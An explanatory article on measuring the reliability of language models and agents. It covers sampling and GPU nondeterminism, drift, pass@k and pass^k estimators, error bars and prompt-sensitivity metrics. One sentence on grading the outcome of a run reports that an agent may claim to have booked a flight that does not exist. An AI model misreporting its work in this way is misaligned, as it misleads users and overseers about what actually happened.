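# Measuring the reliability of language models and agents: incomplete prompts, behaviour drift and failure in long tasks

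## What reliability means and why the same model gives different results

A language model's reliability is how dependably it succeeds when someone repeats a task, rewords the request, returns a month later or gives it a longer task. Its capability is how often it succeeds on average. Most published scores measure capability, usually from one attempt at each task, and a system can score well even if nobody can predict which attempts will fail.

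*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between capability and reliability with an airline's customer-service agent. The agent receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. Suppose the airline now tests two such agents on 100 requests, and each decides 60 of them correctly. One agent gets the same 60 right every time, so the airline can find the other 40 and send them to its staff. The other has a 60% chance of getting each request right, so the airline can't pick out the ones it will get wrong. Both agents have the same capability, but the first is far easier to manage, which the airline can discover only by running the test repeatedly.

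Models do not necessarily become more reliable as they improve. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but below 100%, a higher success rate does not guarantee greater consistency. They expect current agents to stay below 100% because researchers keep writing harder tests.

Reliability engineering, which is used to certify aircraft and reactors, defines reliability more strictly as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want to keep this definition for AI. They ask that every reliability claim include a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition fits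 agents yet, because "failure" is ambiguous when an agent reaches the right outcome unsafely, nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. They instead use measurable proxies, grouped into a profile of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### The parts of a test

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model writes by adding one token at a time. The prompt is the text it starts from, such as instructions, a question or documents. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, such as a database lookup or a function that issues refunds. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

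A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent did and observed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Evaluators usually score results with a simple check, such as running a program's tests, when one will work. Otherwise, they often use a judge model, a second language model that grades the output of the first.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cautions that a score measures a model and its scaffold together, so the same model in a different scaffold is a different agent. It also cautions that evaluations should often grade the state of the world after the run, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

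### Five sources of variation

The refund agent gave two answers to one request with nothing altered. This is randomness within a fixed setup.

Rewording a request is a separate source of variation in results. Rabanser and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that books correctly when the customer asks for a flight "departing Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM".

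Sometimes a prompt omits an important requirement, so several incompatible responses fit it. Anthropic reports an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can follow the instructions and still fail.

Results can also change over time, because the company that serves a model may alter it without changing its name. Finally, reliability depends on task length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps about 82% of the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, but the calculation shows why a short test can overstate how reliable a system will be on long tasks.

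In practice, these sources of variation occur together. An evaluator who rewords a prompt and gets a different answer has learned little about the effect of rewording until she knows how often the answer changes with the same prompt. She therefore has to compare the effects of the other four sources with the randomness within a fixed setup.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, divide the causes differently, by the layer of the system where variation enters: the choice of tokens, the computation behind that choice, the assembly of the prompt, the software that turns text into actions, and the tools and outside world. This helps with repairs because each layer needs its own control. For example, fixing the random numbers does not stop a database record from changing between two runs.

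### Sampling and temperature

Most of the deliberate randomness comes from the way the software picks each token. The model gives every candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example of a refund dispute in which the agent's next token selects one of four actions, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

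| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At temperature 1, the agent takes an action other than the most likely one in about 36% of runs. (Real models write a tool's name as several tokens, but the first token that differs has the same effect.) In a chat, a different token might change the phrasing, but in an agent it can mean a different tool call, which returns different information. That information becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next step, so two runs that diverge at one token may never converge again.

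Sampling is still repeatable in principle. The "random" draws come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Two runs with the same seed, model, prompt and numerical conditions therefore give the same text, although the numerical conditions are hard to keep the same.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token, with no random draw. This is called greedy decoding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) observed that evaluators, judge-model workflows and regression tests rely on greedy decoding being reproducible, but in practice it often isn't.

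The problem starts with rounding, because computers store floating-point numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for each token. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can reverse their ranking.

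*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI research company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the change in the order of addition between two identical requests to batch size. Servers process requests from many users together in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the low-level routines on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. One user's answer can thus depend on how busy the server is. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead pointed to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. The Thinking Machines Lab article disputed that explanation, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives exactly the same bits.

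In the article's main experiment, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers substituted kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But in a separate speed test on a smaller model, the better version of the new kernels took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26.

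Hardware can also change a model's results. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across configurations, and its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic both figures were zero. In one example, the most likely token changed between configurations. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

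The 9-point figure is the extreme case. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The accuracy of the two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points on both sets. Still, when two reasoning models are each run once with greedy decoding on a small benchmark, a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one is better.

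Engineers who run a model on their own machines can remove much of this variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, wrote kernels whose results matched bit for bit on three generations of Nvidia GPU, at least for the linear layers that do most of the arithmetic. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot do this, and sometimes they cannot set the temperature either. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times at temperature zero to exclude sampling, but the reasoning models they tested had no temperature setting and ran on the providers' defaults. Sampling may therefore account for part of the measured inconsistency in those models.

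### Three things called drift

Researchers use "drift" for at least three phenomena. Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a deployed model responds to the same inputs. Input drift is a change in the requests that reach the model. For example, an airline's agent may succeed less often in a week of storms because more customers bring complicated cancellations. Run-to-run noise is the variation described above, which occurs even when neither the model nor the requests change.

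The literature uses "drift" for several different things. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses "model drift" to cover silent updates by the provider, shifts in user requests and the decline in quality on very long prompts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls ordinary differences between repeated runs "baseline behavioural drift", though it distinguishes them from change over time.

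Behaviour drift also includes changes other than the replacement of one model by another. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) focuses on a service that keeps the label gpt-4o-2024-08-06 although its configuration may have changed since the last test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count any systematic shift in a service's outputs as drift, whether from retraining, a new hidden instruction or different GPUs, because each can break an application that depends on the service. Random fluctuation does not count. For example, when they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned varied around a steady average.

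An evaluator can design a test that separates input drift, noise and behaviour drift. Sending the same fixed prompts each time rules out input drift, and repeating them many times in a short period measures the noise. A later difference larger than the noise is then evidence of behaviour drift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) warns that, without a noise estimate, a very sensitive detector will pick up variation caused by the hardware, so the estimate matters more as detectors improve.

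Prompts can change between runs even when testers mean to keep them fixed. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, inserts the date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model different text from one day to the next. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed, which looked like hardware noise.

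### Four kinds of validation

A metric that changes when something goes wrong may also change for harmless reasons. Validation is evidence that a metric measures what its makers claim, and there are four main kinds.

One way to test a metric is to change a model on purpose and see whether the metric detects it. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark for this, making 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models. Some copies had as little as one step of further training, while others had weights deleted or random noise added. They also compared each original with itself 1,000 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Such a test can show how sensitive a metric is, but only to the kinds of change that someone thought to make.

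Agreement with human labels matters most for judge models. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate them against human experts, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends re-running a fixed set of examples with known properties, such as labels that people have agreed on, whenever the provider, model version or settings change. Reference answers can also be wrong. An earlier audit of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. On the full set, an agent that was confident in a correct answer could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

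A metric should also give about the same result when someone repeats the measurement. A single greedy run on AIME 2024 in 16-bit arithmetic does badly on this criterion, according to Yuan and colleagues' figures. Stability alone proves little, because a judge model that passes every answer, right or wrong, is perfectly stable.

The last kind is whether scores predict results in real use, where systems with better scores should fail less often. Pan and colleagues explain that this evidence is hard to get because operators may record failures but rarely record exposure, the number of tasks or hours over which the failures occurred. An airline that knows of twelve wrongful refunds can't work out a failure rate until it knows how many requests the agent handled and whether the agent's model, prompt or tools changed during that period.

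## Repeated runs of the same task: pass@k, pass^k and their error bars

To measure the randomness within a fixed setup, an evaluator runs each task several times, changes nothing between runs and counts the successes. She can then estimate three quantities. Pass@1 is the probability that one run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

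$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and a benchmark's score on either metric is the average of these values over its tasks.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten candidate programs, test them and keep one that works. For the airline's refund agent, pass^k is more suitable because nobody picks the best of five decisions. The usual estimator for pass@k comes from OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark whose airline tasks later turned out to contain many errors.

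The metrics distinguish between the two airline agents that each decided 60% of requests correctly. Agent A always solves the same six tasks in ten, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

B is far more useful if there is a good way to check answers, since five attempts almost always include a correct one. Otherwise A is better, because B succeeds on all five repeats of a task only about one time in thirteen.

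### Estimating the metrics from a few runs

Nobody knows $p$, so the evaluator has to work from $c$ successes in $n$ runs. The standard estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The pass^k estimator is the share of those sets in which every run succeeded.

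If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because ten runs contain 45 different sets of eight and only one set leaves out both failures. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead.

The power calculation allows the same run to be drawn more than once, although redrawing an old success is not equivalent to running the task again. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the calculation is also biased upward. If an agent's true success rate is exactly 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Some batches of ten runs will have nine or ten successes and others six or seven, and taking the eighth power raises the estimates from the lucky batches more than it lowers those from the unlucky ones. Over many batches, the power calculation averages 28.7%, while the subset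 estimator averages the correct 16.8%.

That does not make 2.2% a good estimate for this one task. With $k=8$ and $n=10$, the subset estimator can return only four values: 0% for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. For the agent with a true rate of 80%, its standard deviation is 30 percentage points, nearly twice the quantity it estimates. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance from the overlap between sets. If $w_r$ is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of $k$ runs have exactly $r$ runs in common, then

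$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r} w_r\,(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k})$$

The variance is larger when the sets overlap more. Any two sets of eight runs out of ten share at least six runs, so the 45 sets contain little more information than one set. With 40 runs, the standard deviation drops to about 11 points.

Averaging over hundreds of tasks also reduces this noise, but not the bias of the power calculation. A benchmark should therefore use the subset estimator, even though its estimates for single tasks are noisy. Evaluators should also distrust a perfect record. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimated standard error of zero, yet an agent with a true success rate of 80% produces that record about 11% of the time.

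### Recent pass^k results

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks. Most tasks were office workflows across several software services, and some were consultations with a simulated client. A run passed if it scored above 0.75 on a scale that covers completion, safety and recovery from errors. Five of the models, all from around spring 2026, had the following results.

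| Model | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 37.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks at least once in three tries (pass@3), but the share solved in all three (pass^3) was ten points higher for Sonnet. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass^3 of 75.2% on the workflow tasks, compared with 70.8% for Opus 4.6. Ye and colleagues also made the simulated services fail at random. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60% of calls, pass@3 stayed nearly flat while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points.

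The gap is wider on harder work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks such as writing tests and reorganising code. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Sonnet 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Code, had a pass@1 of 31.6% and a pass^3 of 14.4%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Agent S3 with the older GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% all ten times.

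Comparing pass@k with pass^k can show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b, an open-weight model, before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. Average success rose clearly and estimated pass^k rose too, but pass@20 barely changed. The training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

### Why the average success rate cannot stand in for pass^k

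It is tempting to take a published pass@1 and raise it to the power $k$. The result is almost always too low. Write $p_i$ for the success probability on task $i$ and $\mu$ for the average over tasks. For $k$ of at least 1, the curve $x^k$ never falls below its tangent line at $\mu$, so

$$p_i^k \ge \mu^k + k\mu^{k-1}(p_i-\mu)$$

When we average both sides over the tasks, the last term becomes zero because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. Average pass^k is therefore at least $\mu^k$. For $k$ above 1, the two are equal only if every task has the same success probability, as for agent B. For $k=2$, the difference equals the variance of the $p_i$ across tasks.

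Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects that scores solutions with each project's unit tests. The open-weight model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 10% (0.635^5), but it was 49.1%. For a weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, the same calculation gives 0.5%, but the measured value was 15.5%.

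Real agents thus fall between A and B. They solve some tasks nearly always, fail others nearly always and are unpredictable on the rest. *AgentLens* (2026) found this pattern when it ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on 16. An engineer trying to make this agent more reliable can start with those 16.

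### The error bar on a benchmark score

A benchmark score is uncertain because the runs could have gone differently and because the benchmark could have contained different tasks. Suppose the benchmark has $M$ tasks and the evaluator runs each $n$ times. Suppose also that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population, in which success probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$.

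For a given task with success probability $p$, the observed success rate over $n$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The choice of task adds a variance of $\tau^2$. The two contributions add up, because the run noise averages to zero whichever task the draw produced. Averaging over $M$ independent tasks then divides the total by $M$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{M}$$

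where E stands for the average over the population of tasks. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

Suppose the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator can do 400 runs. If she runs 20 tasks 20 times each, the standard error of the score is 6.8 percentage points. If she runs 400 tasks once each, it is 2.5 points. Even an unlimited number of runs on the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 6.5 points. Extra runs per task reduce the error most for an agent like B, for which all the variation is run noise, and not at all for an agent like A, which gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

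All this applies when the evaluator wants to predict performance on new tasks of the same kind. If she cares only about these particular tasks, for example when checking whether an update broke anything in a fixed test suite, $\tau^2$ drops out and more runs can make the error as small as she likes. But as Milletarì and Kundu point out, no number of runs can correct for a benchmark that doesn't resemble the work the agent will do.

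A common mistake is to treat every run as a new task, which makes the error bars too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling all 400 runs gave 2.5. Raghavendra and colleagues' intervals for SWE Atlas have the same problem. They report a score of 43.5% ± 3.3 points for GPT-5.4, which is the interval for 852 independent trials, but they ran 284 tasks three times each. Their pass@1 and pass^3 imply an interval of roughly ±5 points for new tasks of this kind.

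### How noisy are SWE-bench Verified scores?

To measure the noise between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds, each at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. A two-point gain reported from a single run of a new agent may therefore be noise.

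Setting the temperature to zero left the spread about as large as before and lowered DeepSWE-preview's average success by 11 points in one scaffold. It only delayed the point at which two runs diverged, from a median of the 5th token to the 56th for that model. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens about a task in the web framework Django. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

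For two agents with run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of full benchmark runs per agent needed to detect a true difference of $\delta$ is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues report. One run can be enough to detect a ten-point gain.

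These numbers apply to the fixed set of 500 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the variance formula gives DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% in its better scaffold, a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points after one run, 1.6 after ten and 1.5 after infinitely many. Repeated runs are therefore worth doing to rank two agents on SWE-bench Verified itself, but they add little to an estimate of how often an agent will fix bugs in other projects. Adding tasks from those projects would improve that estimate more.

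An agent's behaviour can also vary between runs even when its average score is steady. When *SWE-agent* (2024) ran an agent based on GPT-4 six times on a smaller version of the benchmark, the agent's score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%. Yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it must have solved a rather different set each time.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's test of the Qwen model on banking support, the original scored 47.9% with a standard error of 3.0 points, and the retrained version scored 62.4% with a standard error of 3.4. The standard error of the 14.5-point gap was only 1.2.

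Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two paired tests on OSWorld. For McNemar's test, the evaluator calls a task reliably solved if every run succeeds. She counts the tasks that became reliably solved under the new setting, $b$, and those that stopped being so, $c$ (a different $c$ from the number of successes above), and computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the new setting makes no difference, a task that changes status is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A gain of 30 tasks and a loss of 10 gives $\chi^2 = 10$, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 experiments. A gain of 110 and a loss of 90 is the same net improvement, but $\chi^2$ is only 2, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six.

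McNemar's test ignores a task that improves from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts such changes. It ranks the tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then compares the sum of the ranks for tasks that improved with the sum for tasks that got worse.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used these tests to check whether removing randomness makes an agent reliable. They ran three small open-weight models at temperature zero, using software that gives the same result for any batch size. This removes the numerical noise that Thinking Machines Lab had traced to server load. Two models improved, with net gains of 20 and 19 reliably solved tasks. The third, a Qwen model, lost 20, and its pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Decoding at temperature zero can make a model repeat a bad approach as consistently as a good one. None of the three models became fully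 repeatable, presumably because the desktop environment still varied between runs.

### Unit tests are not runs

The pass@k formula gives meaningless results if $n$ and $c$ count the wrong things. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes implementations that set $n$ to the number of unit tests for one submitted program and $c$ to the number it passed. Suppose one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Neither program works, but the misapplied formula gives the first a pass@5 of 97.6% and the second 100%. The second gets 100% because it failed only three tests, so any set of five must include at least one it passed.

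The tests of one program all belong to a single run and tend to pass or fail together, so the correct procedure is to run the agent several times and count a run as a success only if the program passes every test. Scoring whole programs instead of individual tests matters even for a single run. In a pilot on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Code's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task in five.

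Jiang and colleagues estimate that the mistake inflates scores by 85 to 97 points. That figure is close to the worst case because it comes from simulated agents whose programs almost always fail at least one test. Their replacement metric, reliability@k, is misleadingly named because it is ordinary pass@k applied to whole runs, so it still rewards an agent that succeeds once in five attempts.

### Repeatable and random errors

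An agent that fails a task 40% of the time may make the same mistake in each failed run or a new one every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0, the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and at 1, its mistakes follow no pattern.

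For tasks that an agent simply passes or fails, this measure is closely related to pass^k. With squared error, a task with success probability $p$ has an expected error of $1-p$, which splits into a bias part of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance part of $p(1-p)$. Summing over tasks gives

$$\text{random share} = \frac{\text{pass@}1-\text{pass}^{\wedge}2}{1-\text{pass@}1}$$

Agent A scores 0 and agent B scores 60%. Hägele and colleagues use more detailed versions, which for multiple-choice questions are based on the probabilities of the answer options and for SWE-bench on which unit tests pass.

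In most experiments, the researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the long attempts were more random, although accuracy was about the same. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more repeatable on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

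Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputed that inference in February 2026, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He wrote that larger models were equally or less incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also objected that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A model that is almost never wrong can have a random share near 100%, while a broken model that always gives the same answer has a share of zero. The pass/fail arithmetic supports this objection, because the random share on a single task equals the success rate $p$ and so rises from 10% to 90% when the success rate does.

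The researchers' side conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Co-author Sohl-Dickstein defended the approach, arguing that simple, measurable definitions and observed trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

The objection about ratios doesn't apply to the comparison of long and short attempts, since accuracy was similar in both groups. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the result, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can. This would be a property of the questions, not of the models. A further post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, objects that the random share combines failures with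 different causes and remedies.

The measure is still useful for the narrower purpose of deciding whether repeated runs can reduce an agent's errors. If most of the errors are random, an engineer can reduce them by running the agent several times and taking a majority vote, provided the actions can be undone. If the errors repeat, she will get the same wrong answer each time and has to change the model, the prompt or the tools.

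## Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. To measure it, an evaluator writes several versions of each prompt, checks that they mean the same thing, runs them all and summarises how much the results differ. The check matters because a version that asks for something slightly different may call for a different answer.

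Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite benchmark questions with cues such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". They discarded versions that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, then had other models judge whether the rest asked the same thing. People who examined 1,072 of the pairs agreed with the models' judgments on 97–98% of them. Still, if 3% of the accepted versions changed the meaning, a question with eight accepted versions would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one with a changed meaning.

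### Summarising the differences

The simplest summary is the best-to-worst spread, which is the benchmark score under the best wording minus the score under the worst. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that FormatSpread, a 2024 method from Sclar and colleagues, found spreads of up to 76 points from trivial changes of format. One drawback is that the spread depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries, since an extra wording can widen it but never narrow it.

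Quantiles depend less on the extremes. The 5th percentile over 100 templates is roughly the score that 95 of them reach or exceed. PromptEval, published by Polo and colleagues in 2024, estimates these quantiles without running every template on every question. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluating models on multiple prompts and choosing the summary statistic to suit the use.

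All of these methods compare benchmark totals, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore compare wordings question by question. Let $Y_i(a)$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $m$ wordings and $N$ questions, their PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average difference between pairs of wordings:

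$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{a<b}|Y_i(a)-Y_i(b)|}{\binom{m}{2}}$$

Suppose a model answers four questions under four wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Question 4 | right | right | right | wrong |

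Every wording scores 75%, so the best-to-worst spread is zero. But each question has six pairs of wordings, and in three of them the two wordings get different scores, so the PSS is 0.5. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a PSS below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. As with any measure of stability, a low score is not evidence of accuracy.

The October 2026 paper by Faghih and colleagues keeps more of the information. It records each question's probability of success across its wordings, $A_q$, which the researchers call its accessibility. The set of these probabilities over a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile. From the profile they calculate the equivalents of pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of runs:

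$$\text{Access@}k = \text{E}[1-(1-A_q)^k], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \text{E}[A_q^k]$$

When answers are either right or wrong, PSS is twice the difference between average accessibility and Reliable@2. In the example, these are 0.75 and 0.5, so PSS is again 0.5.

### Is the model at fault, or the test?

Some of the largest reported effects of rewording come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and graded the answers in two ways. Conventional scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options or matches the model's text against a fixed form. The second method used a judge model to decide whether a response meant the same as the correct answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring,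 with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional grader could recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little with either method.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute prompt sensitivity to missing instructions. A minimal prompt for sentiment analysis may contain a film review and little else. The software then picks whichever of "positive" and "negative" is the more likely next token, even if both are very unlikely. Using small open-weight models, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible answers. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 2–3% on average with instructions and by 20–30% without them. But instructions sometimes lowered accuracy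 or increased the variation, and the researchers concede that instructions alone do not solve the problem. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helped more consistently.

These explanations overlap. Hua and colleagues' templates already contained instructions, yet scores varied widely under conventional scoring, so instructions aren't always enough. Pecher and colleagues reduced the variation while still scoring by token probabilities, so scoring that way doesn't always cause wide variation. In both experiments, the variation seems to arise when the model tends to answer in one form and the grader checks for another. A clearer prompt or a more flexible grader can fix that mismatch.

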